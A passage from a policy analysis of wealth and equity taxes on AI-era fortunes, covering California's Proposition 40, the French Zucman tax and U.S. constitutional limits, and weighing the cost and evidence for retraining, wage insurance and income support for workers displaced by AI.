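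The Hoover result is more sensitive. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the Hoover inputs | Net present value |
|---|---|
| No change | −$25 billion |
| Net discount rate of 1.5% | −$87 billion |
| Billionaires pay $3 billion a year in income tax, not $4.55 billion | +$1 billion |
| Net discount rate of 4.5% | +$5 billion |
| Only the six announced leavers go | +$20 billion |
| The state loses the income tax for five years, not for ever | +$42 billion |

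Whether the tax produces a net gain or loss depends most on how long the income tax losses last. The Hoover team found a net loss in 71% of its simulations, but all of them assumed that income tax losses would be permanent. In another version of its paper, which also allows for the chance that courts strike the tax down, the team estimates a yield of about $30 billion and a net present value of −$38.9 billion.

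The Legislative Analyst's Office, a non-partisan adviser to California's legislature, expected the tax to raise "tens of billions of dollars" and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. At the same 2.73% rate, a permanent loss of $1 billion a year equals a one-time loss of about $37 billion, so on the office's figures the state would probably have gained or come close to breaking even. The office's earlier estimate, from December 2025, set no upper limit on the loss, putting it at "hundreds of millions of dollars or more per year" (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025).

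The company filings are strong evidence that the richest founders would take little income tax with them, so the tax seems more likely to have produced a net gain for California than a loss. But the gain would probably have been well below $100 billion if Page and Brin had won their residency cases, or if a court had moved the residency date and given others time to leave. Voters rejected the measure, so California will collect no wealth tax, but it will still lose income tax from anyone who left because of the measure and doesn't return.

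### Would anyone believe the tax was one-time?

Boll and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for billionaires to leave permanently because of a tax they will pay only once. Anyone who left would have reason to return when no second tax came, and new billionaires would replace some of those who didn't. Jaros replied to Paviour that departures depend on "whether billionaires believe it will be levied again", and thinks they almost certainly would believe that.

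California's record of extending a temporary tax gives founders some reason to leave. Voters approved a temporary rise in income tax on high earners in 2012 and extended it in 2016, and another measure on the November 2026 ballot proposed to make it permanent. Proposition 40 would also have removed a constitutional limit of 0.4% on taxes on financial and other intangible assets. According to the Hoover Institution's guide, two-thirds of the legislature could then have changed the wealth tax's rate or threshold, or made it recurring. Galle and colleagues answer that a two-thirds majority is hard to win, but Boll and colleagues accept that passing the tax would probably have made future wealth taxes in California more likely.

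Converting the tax into an annual cost gives an estimate of how much founders' expectations of future taxes matter. At a discount rate of 3%, a single 5% tax costs a founder about as much as an annual tax of 0.15%. If each percentage point of annual tax drives away 10% of the base, as studies of Spain and Switzerland suggest, a single tax would drive away about 1.5%. If founders expected a 5% tax every ten years, the cost would be about 0.5% a year and the loss about 5%. The Hoover team's $40 billion estimate implies that 57% of the base leaves. That is closer to the loss from a 5% tax every year, which would be 39% to 50% depending on whether the effect compounds.

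The conversion understates the response if founders learn of the residency date well in advance, because they could move for a year, avoid the whole 5% tax and come back. The closest American evidence comes from state estate taxes. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that these taxes, at an average rate of about 8%, reduced the number of billionaires who died in a state by 35%. Boll and colleagues scale this down to a 21% loss for a 5% tax that people knew about in advance. They think 21% overstates the likely response, because retired billionaires are freer to move than founders who still run companies.

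### What happened after earlier taxes

Researchers have measured migration in response to annual wealth taxes in four European countries. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group that favours more public spending, reviewed the results, and Boll and colleagues add detail on Spain and Switzerland.

| Place | What researchers compared | Effect of one percentage point more wealth tax |
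|---|---|---|
| Spain | Madrid, which had no regional wealth tax, with regions that did | 8% to 10% fewer wealthy taxpayers |
| Switzerland | Cantons (regions) with different tax rates | About 10% less taxable wealth because of moves |
| Sweden and Denmark | Periods before and after national tax cuts and repeals | About 2% fewer wealthy taxpayers |

The number of wealthy taxpayers in Spain's Madrid region rose by 7.5% relative to other regions. Some of them probably didn't move, but claimed a second home there as their main one. In Switzerland, each percentage point of wealth tax reduced reported wealth by 43%, but only about a quarter of that reduction came from people moving.

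People in Spain and Switzerland could avoid the tax by moving within their own country, while Swedes and Danes had to leave theirs. This probably explains much of the difference, though the taxes and periods also differed. Rauh and the rest of the Hoover team call their estimate conservative, arguing that European taxpayers had to move to another country, whereas Californians need only change states. The Spanish and Swiss studies weaken this argument because they already measure moves within one country.

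None of these studies is a close match for California. The European taxes were annual and applied to millionaires, most of whom were far less wealthy than Page or Brin. Billionaires can more easily afford to move, but a founder who runs a company in Silicon Valley may have more reason to stay.

California's 2012 income tax increase shows that people can reduce their tax without moving away. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that the increase raised the annual departure rate of top-bracket taxpayers by 0.8 percentage points, or about 535 people out of nearly 67,000. Three other researchers used the same tax records and found almost no effect. Farka (2026) explains in *California Wealth Tax* that these researchers counted only people who stopped filing as Californians altogether, while Rauh and Shyu also counted those who became non-residents but still earned money in the state. Rauh and Shyu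 also found that behavioural changes cost the state 45% of the expected extra revenue in the first year. More than 90% of that loss came from people who stayed and reported less income.

Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022. The industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke, one of the richest Norwegians, moved to Switzerland that year, and other wealthy people followed. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Failures of Wealth Taxation* cites Norway's experience as a warning to other countries. These departures are weaker evidence than the Swedish and Danish research, because they do not show how many of the people would have left anyway or how much of the tax base stayed.

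Norway responded by tightening its exit tax, a charge on people's unrealised gains when they leave. Under the rules it proposed in 2024, a founder who emigrated would owe about 38% of the gain on their shares and have up to 12 years to pay. That is about $380 million on a gain of $1 billion. A wealth tax of 1.1% a year on a $1 billion fortune would take about 35 years to cost as much. The exit tax therefore discourages people from leaving to avoid the wealth tax, but it may also discourage entrepreneurs from settling in Norway.

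### Would companies and jobs follow?

Whether the jobs leave matters more to workers than whether the founder does. A company can stay in California after its founder leaves, and the state taxes a company's profits according to where it sells its products. If Tesla makes a fifth of its American sales in California, it pays California tax on a fifth of its American profit, wherever Elon Musk lives.

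The Hoover Institution cites Tesla and Oracle as companies whose later growth went to other states. The effect of founders moving away could build slowly, as they open new offices near their new homes. In Sweden and Denmark, business owners' departures reduced activity, but other businesses made up much of the loss.

California start-ups received about 82% of American venture capital in the first half of 2026, while Proposition 40 was pending, compared with an average of 48% between 2006 and 2024. But a few large deals for AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the increase, so the figures are weak evidence of where future founders will start companies.

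### Why a national tax is harder to escape

California can tax people's worldwide wealth only while they live there. Brin could leave its tax base by moving to Nevada, but he would still owe a federal wealth tax. He would owe it even in Switzerland unless he gave up his citizenship.

The federal government already treats giving up citizenship much like selling assets, and charges income tax of up to 23.8% on unrealised gains. A founder with $10 billion of shares that cost almost nothing would owe about $2.4 billion. The 60% charge in the Sanders bill would take $6 billion of the same fortune.

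A state can try something similar on a smaller scale. An earlier California proposal for an annual wealth tax would have kept taxing people for three years after they left, on 75%, then 50%, then 25% of their wealth. At a rate of 1.5%, someone worth $10 billion would have paid roughly $225 million after leaving. A person could still have avoided the tax entirely by moving before it passed.

Boll and colleagues use a formula for the annual rate that would raise the most money in the long run:

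Revenue-maximising rate = 1 ÷ (1 + years of past tax + percentage of base lost per point of tax)

Each year's payment leaves a smaller fortune to tax the next year, so the rate that raises the most revenue depends on how many years people have been taxed. California's billionaires have been on the *Forbes* list for about 15 years on average, weighted by wealth. If a state loses 10% of its taxable wealth to people moving away for each percentage point of tax, the rate that raises the most revenue is 1 ÷ 26, or 3.8%. If nobody could leave, it would be 1 ÷ 16, or about 6.3%, which is above the 5% in the Sanders bill.

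But taxing people by citizenship only stops them from escaping the tax by moving. If Americans reduced their reported wealth by 8% for each point of tax, the figure the Tax Foundation uses, the national rate that raises the most money in the long run would be about 4.2%, slightly below the Sanders rate. An engineer from India or France who has not yet become American could also avoid both the wealth tax and the exit charge by founding an AI company in another country.

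## Can a tax on founders' shares be valued, paid and upheld in court?

A national wealth tax is harder to escape than a state one but also harder to defend in court. Both require a price for everything a founder owns and a way for the founder to pay. Shares in listed companies cause few problems with valuation or payment. Valuation and payment are harder for founders of private AI companies, who may be worth billions on paper while their companies lose money.

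### Putting a price on the shares

Proposition 40 would have valued listed shares at their market price on 31 December 2026. *Forbes* estimates that listed shares make up 72% of Californian billionaires' wealth, as Galle and colleagues note. For private companies, the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* gives a formula:

Company value = book value + 7.5 × average annual profit over three years

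Book value is what a company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts. The formula treats a loss as zero profit. Switzerland has used this method for decades. It can work for an established family business, but not for an AI start-up, whose value lies in profits it may make years from now. Under the measure, a company therefore could not be valued at less than investors had valued it in any funding round or share sale within the past two years, unless the founder had strong evidence that the investors' valuation was far too high.

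The measure also presumed that a founder owned at least as large a percentage of a private company as the percentage of its votes the founder held.

Take the earlier example of an AI company worth $50 billion, whose founder owns a fifth of the shares and has 60% of the votes. Suppose it is private, has a book value of $2 billion and has always lost money:

| Method | Value of the company | Founder's percentage | Taxable stake | Tax at 5% |
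|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | $2 billion | 20% | $400 million | None |
| Latest funding round | $50 billion | 20% | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Latest funding round and voting rule | $50 billion | 60% | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |

Under the formula alone, the founder would not count as a billionaire. The voting rule would triple the bill from $500 million to $1.5 billion, or 15% of what the shares are worth.

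The funding-round figure is the most sensible of the three, though it is probably too high. Investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founder gets anything if the company fails. The founder's ordinary shares are worth less, but the measure barred discounts for stakes that are small or hard to sell. Stout, a valuation firm, points out that this conflicts with the measure's requirement that appraisers find the price a willing buyer would pay.

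### Could votes count as wealth?

Galle and colleagues say that founders who object to the voting rule "can always submit an appraisal" instead, but the text would also require clear and convincing evidence that the rule substantially overstated the stake. A share register showing 20% ownership would probably be enough. If the tax board rejected a $10 billion appraisal and the courts settled on $30 billion, the founder would owe another $1 billion in tax and a penalty of up to $400 million. The appraiser could owe up to $40 million.

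Most of the public argument was about listed companies, where many founders hold special shares with extra votes. Walczak, in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, calculated what some of them would owe if the voting rule applied:

| Founder | Share of company | Share of votes | Value of stake | Tax on the stake | Tax if votes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Xu (DoorDash) | 2.6% | 57.6% | $2.4 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
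| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 13.6% | 61.0% | $215 billion | $10.8 billion | $48.2 billion |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 3.8% | 3.8% | $170 billion | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion |

Xu would owe more than his shares are worth. The drafters replied that the voting rule does not apply to listed companies. Walczak's second article, *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, argued that it might. The special shares turn into ordinary shares when the founder sells them, so they never trade on an exchange and may fall outside the measure's definition of a publicly traded asset. But the definition also covers assets whose value the tax board can readily work out by similar means, and the board can do that from the price of the ordinary shares.

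Walczak accepts that the drafters did not intend to tax votes in listed companies, and thinks Xu would almost certainly have won. In *The architects of California's wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*, Sosa (2026) reported that Brian Galle, one of the drafters, said a judge would rely on the drafters' public statements about what they meant. The tax board declined to comment. The drafters' reading would probably have prevailed for founders of listed companies. Founders of private start-ups had more reason to worry, because the voting rule plainly applied to them. Legislators could avoid the problem in a future tax by counting only the founder's economic share.

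### What if the founder has no cash?

The founder in the example owes $500 million, and the company pays a salary but no dividends. Selling shares is the simplest way to raise the money, but the sale is also taxed. At the combined top rate of 37.1%, a Californian founder would have to sell about $795 million of shares, or 8% of the stake rather than 5%, to have $500 million left after tax. Galle and colleagues leave out the tax on the sale when they calculate that Zuckerberg could pay by selling 5% of his shares. He would still keep most of the votes if he sold 8%.

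Founders of private companies may struggle to find buyers for their shares or may need the company's permission to sell. They could borrow instead, paying $25 million a year in interest on a $500 million loan at 5%. Galle and colleagues are sure that any billionaire could get such a loan, but lenders may be wary of lending against hard-to-sell shares in a loss-making company.

Proposition 40 offered two alternatives, one of which let a founder pay over five years. The 15% charge for doing so would add $75 million to the $500 million bill, and the founder would still owe the full amount if the company collapsed after the first payment.

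The second alternative was a deferral account, under which the founder would pay nothing at first and the state would take 5% of whatever the founder later took out of the company through share sales or dividends. The table shows what the founder would give up under each method, excluding capital gains tax, if the stake later doubled or fell by 80%.

| Method | Stake rises to $20 billion | Stake falls to $2 billion |
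|---|---|---|
| Cash at once | $500 million | $500 million |
| Five instalments | $575 million | $575 million |
| Deferral account, then sale | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Payment in shares | Shares worth $1 billion | Shares worth $100 million |

Walczak correctly objects that the deferral account would let California tax growth that happened after the founder had left the state, but the state would also share in any losses. The account's main drawback is delay. A founder might not sell for 20 years, so the state could not rely on the money to retrain people who lose their jobs next year.

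The account also excluded founders whose listed assets were worth at least as much as their tax bill. A founder with a $500 million bill and $501 million of listed shares could not have used it, even though selling the shares could leave only about $315 million after capital gains tax.

### France's 2% floor

The problem of founders without cash has been central to a French debate over a tax that Gabriel Zucman designed. People with more than €100 million would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax every year, making up the difference if their income tax and other personal taxes came to less. The tax would affect about 1,800 households and raise an estimated €15 billion to €20 billion a year, according to Particle.news' *French Senate Rejects 'Zucman Tax' on Ultra-Rich*.

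Opponents' main example is the French AI developer Mistral, according to Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026). Investors valued Mistral at $14 billion before it had made any profit, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand wrote in a French technology newsletter. A founder who owned a tenth of such a company would owe up to $28 million a year. Il Foglio suggests that the tax would have forced Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to sell shares, and that the company might not have doubled its value as a result.

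The first part of the argument is stronger than the second. Mensch would have needed to find the money to pay the tax, but a founder's sale of shares to another investor does not change the company's own funds. The tax could still slow the company if the founder lost control of it, and the prospect of paying every year could persuade entrepreneurs to start companies elsewhere.

Zucman suggests that founders without cash could pay the tax by giving shares to the state. The Socialist Party instead proposed a 3% tax on fortunes above €10 million that would exempt innovative and family firms. Exempting these firms would solve the founders' cash problem but also remove many AI fortunes from the tax.

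Parliament has rejected the idea repeatedly:

- In February 2025 the National Assembly passed the 2% floor.
- In June 2025 the Senate rejected it by 188 votes to 129.
- In October 2025 the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172 during the 2026 budget debate, and also rejected the Socialist version, according to Particle.news' *National Assembly Rejects Zucman Wealth Tax, Intensifying 2026 Budget Standoff*.
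- On 16 October 2026 the Assembly rejected it again, in a debate that was already about the coming presidential election, as Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026) described.
- On 24 November 2026 the Senate's right-wing and centrist majority did the same, Jacquot (2026), in *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, reported.

The tax is therefore not law, and its best chance of revival is probably a change of president or parliament.

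### The case for payment in shares

Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, two American law professors, argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that AI companies should pay a tax in their own shares. They reason that the companies built their models on work the public created, so the public should own part of the result. A company with no profit and little cash can still pay a tax in shares, and the public gains if the company succeeds.

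Payment in shares also avoids most disputes over value. A founder who owes 2% of their shares hands over the same number of shares whether the company is worth $10 billion or $30 billion. Officials would still have to decide whether a founder was rich enough to owe the tax, but they would not need an exact figure for a fortune far above the threshold.

The main drawback of payment in shares, as with the Sanders fund, is that the government must wait for dividends or share sales before it has money to spend. American income tax also normally treats handing over shares to settle a debt as a sale, so founders would owe capital gains tax on the shares they gave up unless Congress exempted them. An annual tax would also build up a large public stake. After ten years, a founder would have 82% of the original shares left at a 2% rate and 60% at a 5% rate. The government could hold its shares without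 voting them if it wanted to leave founders in control.

### Can Congress tax wealth at all?

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to their populations. This rule, called apportionment, makes a wealth tax almost unworkable. California has 12% of the country's people and 27% of its billionaire wealth. If a tax averaging 5% of billionaires' wealth nationwide had to raise 12% of its revenue in California, billionaires there would pay about 2.2%. Billionaires in a state with 1% of the people and 0.1% of the billionaire wealth would pay 50%.

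In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust* (1895), the Supreme Court struck down an income tax because it taxed income from property without apportionment. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, reversed the result by letting Congress tax "incomes, from whatever source derived" without apportionment, but it does not mention wealth.

The latest major case is *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian company that sold farm tools and kept its profits. A 2017 law taxed American shareholders on such profits, and the Moores owed $14,729. They argued they had received no income. The Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two, because the company had received the income and Congress could treat it as belonging to the shareholders.

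The majority expressly left open whether Congress can tax wealth or unrealised gains. But four of the nine justices, two who agreed with the result and two who dissented, wrote that the Sixteenth Amendment covers only realised income. That is a bad sign for a minimum income tax that includes unrealised gains, like the one the Biden administration proposed.

A net wealth tax is not an income tax, so its supporters instead argue that it is not a direct tax. In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), the Court upheld an unapportioned federal tax on carriages. Several justices, some of whom had helped to write the Constitution, suggested that only head taxes and land taxes were direct. They also thought the Constitution could not have been meant to require apportionment where it would produce absurdly unequal rates. On this view, *Pollock* was a mistake, and Congress could tax founders' shares as long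 as it left out land.

Opponents reply that *Pollock* still stands except where the Sixteenth Amendment changed it. They argue that if a tax on the dividends from a share was a direct tax, a tax on the share itself must be one too. In 2012, when the Court upheld the penalty for not having health insurance, Chief Justice John Roberts repeated in his opinion that taxes on personal property are direct. The opponents seem more likely to win, since the Court would have to discard *Pollock* to uphold the tax, but *Moore* shows that the justices prefer to avoid the question when they can.

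A loss in court could be costly if it came after the Treasury had collected the tax, because the government would have to refund the money with interest. A tax on AI companies' revenue, like the one in the House bill, is much safer legally. Courts do not treat a tax on sales as a direct tax, so it only has to apply at the same rates across the country.

### Limits on what a state can tax

The apportionment rule does not apply to states, which have always taxed property. Galle and colleagues point out that Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in *Moore*, thinks federal taxes on property and wealth are limited in order to protect the states' taxes on them. The objections to Proposition 40 were about its date and reach.

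Tax Foundation's *Constitutional Flaws of California's Proposed Wealth Tax* (2026) argues that the residency date was unlawful because it came ten months before the vote. The Supreme Court often allows retroactive changes to existing taxes, but in the 1920s it twice struck down a new gift tax as applied to gifts made before it passed. Galle and colleagues cite California's 2012 income tax increase, which voters approved in November and which applied from that January. But that measure raised an existing tax, while Proposition 40 would have created a new one.

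The residency date mattered to founders who left California in 2026, but not to those who stayed all year, since they would also have been residents on any later date. The larger risk was that judges would strike down the whole tax over the date. The measure called for them to move the date instead, but the Tax Foundation notes that California courts have repeatedly refused to rewrite tax laws.

The measure would also have taxed a former resident's entire fortune at the end of the year. A founder who was worth $10 billion when he moved to Texas in February and $15 billion by December would have owed California $750 million, including $250 million on wealth that grew after the move. States may tax their residents' assets anywhere in the world, but the Constitution requires a connection between the state and what it taxes, and a fair division when more than one state has a claim.

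The Tax Foundation criticises a rule that would have kept at least 25% of the tax for California even when a taxpayer had proved that less was fair. However, where the Constitution required it, the text directed judges to go below 25%, to zero if necessary, and provided credits for other states' taxes. The state could therefore have lost many individual cases without losing the whole tax.

Federal law also bars states from taxing Treasury bonds, which Proposition 40 did not exempt. Walczak thinks billionaires could have reduced their tax by buying these bonds before the valuation date. Founders with large untaxed gains would not have sold shares to buy them, because they would have paid 37.1% tax on the gains to avoid a 5% tax. But they might have borrowed against their shares instead. A founder who borrowed $5 billion against $10 billion of shares and bought bonds with it would have halved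 the taxable fortune, unless the tax board refused to deduct the loan.

No court will decide these questions for Proposition 40, since it never became law. According to the Hoover Institution, payments would have started in April 2027, while the measure's timetable called for a California Supreme Court ruling by November of that year. If the court had struck down the tax, the state might have had to repay money it had already begun to spend.

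### Is an equity levy a tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts do not normally treat even a heavy tax as a taking. In 1916 the Supreme Court left an exception for a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, but judges have almost never applied it.

Opponents of Senator Sanders's 50% share levy would probably rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though growers could receive part of the proceeds if the government sold the raisins at a profit. Shares are also property, and Sanders's levy would give the government votes and board seats as well as shares it could sell.

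Supporters could answer that the raisin programme was not a tax, and that Congress can choose how people pay taxes. The levy would also create new shares instead of seizing existing ones, though the owners' loss would be the same. Supporters would still have to show that the levy was not a direct tax on property, perhaps by calling it a tax on running an AI business. In 1911 the Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, but that tax was 1% of profits.

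A small annual levy that companies could choose to pay in cash would be much easier to defend than a one-time transfer of half the company. The cash option would show that the government wanted revenue rather than control, but it would give up the public control that Sanders wants.

### Rulings in Europe

European courts have mostly objected to how governments designed wealth taxes, not to the taxes themselves. In 1995 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's wealth tax was unfair because it valued property at decades-old prices and financial assets at current ones. Parliament did not fix the valuations, and Germany stopped charging the tax after 1996. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Netherlands could not tax savers on assumed returns higher than their real ones. In 2023 Spain's Constitutional Court upheld a tax on large fortunes that parliament had passed in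 the last days of 2022 and applied to that year's wealth.

France's Constitutional Council is the court most relevant to Zucman's plan. In 2012 it held that an annual wealth tax with rates as high as France's old one, which reached 1.8%, needed a cap linked to the taxpayer's income. Later that year it ruled that the government could not count profits the taxpayer had not received as part of that income. The plan's 2% floor would have to work without such a cap, because it is meant to tax people with large wealth and small taxable incomes. Its supporters would need to persuade the Council that making the richest pay a fair share justifies leaving out the cap.

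## What would retraining and income support cost, and do they work?

Even if a tax on founders survived in court, it would have to raise enough to help displaced workers. The cost depends on how many people lose their jobs, how long they stay out of work and what the government offers them. Supporting 5 million people at $30,000 each would cost $150 billion a year, less than the lowest estimate of what the Sanders wealth tax would raise. Supporting 15 million would cost $450 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate.

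### Fewer wages, less tax

When people lose their jobs, the government pays more in benefits and collects less tax on wages. Taxes on labour make up about two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research institute RAND. RAND expects that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and other highly paid workers losing the most. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a longer RAND study, puts labour's share of federal revenue at 84%, but this includes all individual income tax, even tax on dividends and capital gains, so two-thirds is the better measure of how much revenue depends on wages.

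RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell AI for about what it costs to run.

| | AI at monopoly prices | AI at close to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find similar jobs | A revenue shock like a recession | The same shock, and thinner profits to tax |
| They find no new jobs | Most of the lost wages become profit, which the government taxes more lightly | Wages and profits both shrink, and falling prices reduce revenue further |

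When AI replaces a worker, the federal tax lost depends on whether the company keeps the saving or lowers its prices. An unmarried employee on $100,000 and their employer together pay about $28,500 in federal tax. If AI does the job for almost nothing and the company keeps the whole saving as profit, corporate tax at 21% brings in about $22,600. If competition forces the company to pass the saving on to customers, there is no extra profit to tax, and the federal government has no general sales tax to collect a share of what customers spend. The gap between the tax on the worker's pay and the tax on the profit is wider for higher salaries. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour.

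Faster growth could make up for much of this. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models an economy in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than official forecasts, 6% of workers lose their jobs for good and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt is lower than forecast by 49% of national output. If workers and owners at the top shared the extra income, debt would be lower by 94%, because labour is taxed more heavily than capital. Neither figure includes new spending on displaced workers, an added cost that Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale says policymakers must consider, according to Fortune (2026). The Budget Lab also projects that an AI boom would improve the budget, but by less than past booms did, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's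 deficit problem* (2026).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, thinks it is too early to redesign the tax system. ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of automation. A rough calculation supports part of its case. If the government takes 26% of labour income and 15% of capital income, and AI makes the economy 10% larger, labour's share of national income would have to fall from 60% to 42% before revenue fell at all. Revenue is therefore most at risk if AI replaces workers without adding much growth, or in the early years before the growth arrives.

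Price and Suresh, writing for RAND, recommend taxing wages less, relying more on corporate profit and excise taxes, and stopping companies from avoiding tax by shifting intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. They would consider regulation, special taxes or nationalisation if a few firms earned windfall profits. They would also plan an income programme in case displaced workers found no new jobs, and give it a reliable source of money so that it did not add to the government's problems.

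### What one person's help costs

Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. According to Department of Labor figures, the average payment is roughly $480 a week and the average claim lasts about 15 weeks, for a total of about $7,200. A long-term programme that replaced half of a $60,000 wage for a full year would cost $30,000.

The only federal wage insurance scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to international trade. The scheme paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse, and people who lost jobs after June 2022 cannot claim.

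Training costs vary widely. In a trial called WorkAdvance, short courses run with local employers cost $5,000 to $7,000 a person. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship with a stipend, cost about $28,000.

A public job under the House bill would cost more. At an assumed $20 an hour, the bill's minimum of 30 hours a week comes to $31,200 a year, and payroll tax adds $2,400. The employer's share of the health cover the bill requires is about $8,000 for one person or $20,000 for a family. The total is $42,000 to $54,000 before supervisors, tools and materials, so $60,000 is a reasonable planning figure.

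| Help | Cost per person | 1 million people | 5 million | 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance at the old maximum | $5,000 a year | $5 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion |
| Short course with employers | $6,000 once | $6 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Average unemployment claim | $7,200 once | $7 billion | $36 billion | $108 billion |
| Income support at half of a $60,000 wage | $30,000 a year | $30 billion | $150 billion | $450 billion |
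| Public job | $60,000 a year | $60 billion | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| Federal tax lost on a $60,000 wage | $14,200 a year | $14 billion | $71 billion | $213 billion |

The lost tax in the last row is part of the cost unless higher profits make up for it. Including it raises the annual cost of supporting 5 million people from $150 billion to $221 billion.

Estimates of the average revenue from the Sanders wealth tax over ten years range from $230 billion to $440 billion a year. On any of these estimates, the tax could pay for income support for 5 million people, but not public jobs for 15 million. Sanders and Khanna have already promised the money to other programmes, however. The House tax on AI companies would raise about $3 billion a year from $100 billion of AI revenue, enough to support 100,000 people.

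### Which column is realistic?

The 15 million column counts people out of work at the same time, not everyone who ever loses a job to AI. RAND's figure of 10% to 15% of hours is equivalent to 16 million to 24 million jobs. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 1.1 million to 1.6 million jobs a year. If each person found work within a year, income support would cost $33 billion to $49 billion a year.

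Retraining and income support would cost much more if displacement were faster or more permanent. In Dynan and colleagues' two job-loss scenarios, the number of workers falls by 2%, or about 3 million people, and by 6%, or about 10 million. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives a wider range for 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, or about 170,000 people. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If half of American workers do cognitive jobs, that is about 16 million people. The economy would be growing by 15% a year, so the government could probably afford to support them, but only if it taxed the growth.

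The $30,000 figure leaves out health insurance. Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme, because many Americans lose their cover with their job. They can keep the employer's plan only by paying the full premium, including the share their employer used to pay. For a family, that averages about $27,000 a year, while the average unemployment benefit would come to $25,000 if it lasted all year.

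### What training has achieved

The evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offers training and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lose their jobs to trade, is better than the programme's reputation. Laid-off workers petitioned as a group, and a Department of Labor investigator decided whether trade had cost them their jobs. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so similar groups could get different answers by luck. Benjamin Hyman used this to compare workers with lenient and strict investigators over ten years. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total and were more likely to be working. But the gain in annual earnings shrank to nothing by the tenth year, which Hyman suggests happened because technology kept changing what employers wanted.

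A 2012 government evaluation reached the opposite conclusion. It found that participants earned less four years later than similar unemployed people they were matched with. But participants chose to enrol, and people with poorer prospects may have been more likely to do so. Hyman's result deserves more weight because it relies on differences in investigators' leniency, which are closer to chance. But the programme often trained people for the wrong jobs. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for.

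The government's largest experiment with general job training was less encouraging. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly divided more than 30,000 jobseekers in 28 local areas into three groups. The first got only basic services, such as job listings. The second also got one-to-one counselling and help with their job search, and the third could get money for training as well. The counselling raised earnings modestly. The offer of training money made no detectable difference over the next 30 months, partly because many people without it found training elsewhere.

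Training linked to specific employers has done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screened applicants, taught them skills for a growing local industry and helped them into jobs. Participants earned about a tenth to a third more than similar applicants without a place. The gains lasted, and came mainly from moving people into better-paid jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite reviews that find mixed results for most other public training programmes.

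These trials mostly enrolled low-income people, and the programmes screened out many applicants. Raising someone's pay from $20,000 to $25,000 is a success, but it isn't evidence that a course could replace a displaced lawyer's $150,000 salary. One of the most successful providers, Per Scholas in New York, taught computer support, work that AI may now automate. Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, calls skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption", but they protect people only while employers want them, so short courses that workers can repeat are safer than long ones.

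The United States has never spent much on training and employment services. Its public spending on them, as a share of national output, is less than a fifth of the average among advanced economies. Licensing rules can also make it harder to change careers. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and if states recognised each other's licences, some displaced workers could change jobs sooner at almost no cost to the budget.

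### Wage insurance may pay for itself

The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from the trade programme, which offers it only to workers aged 50 or over. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people slightly too young to qualify. Those who could claim were about 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working during the following two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more in total, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The researchers concluded that the scheme paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax receipts.

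Suppose a worker moves from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one and receives the full $10,000. Each week sooner that the worker starts the new job saves the government about $480 in unemployment benefit and brings in about $210 in federal tax. The scheme therefore breaks even if it gets the worker back to work about 14.5 weeks sooner. Breaking even was easier under the trade programme, which let people in training draw benefits for up to 130 weeks, than it would be for workers whose benefits run out after 26 weeks.

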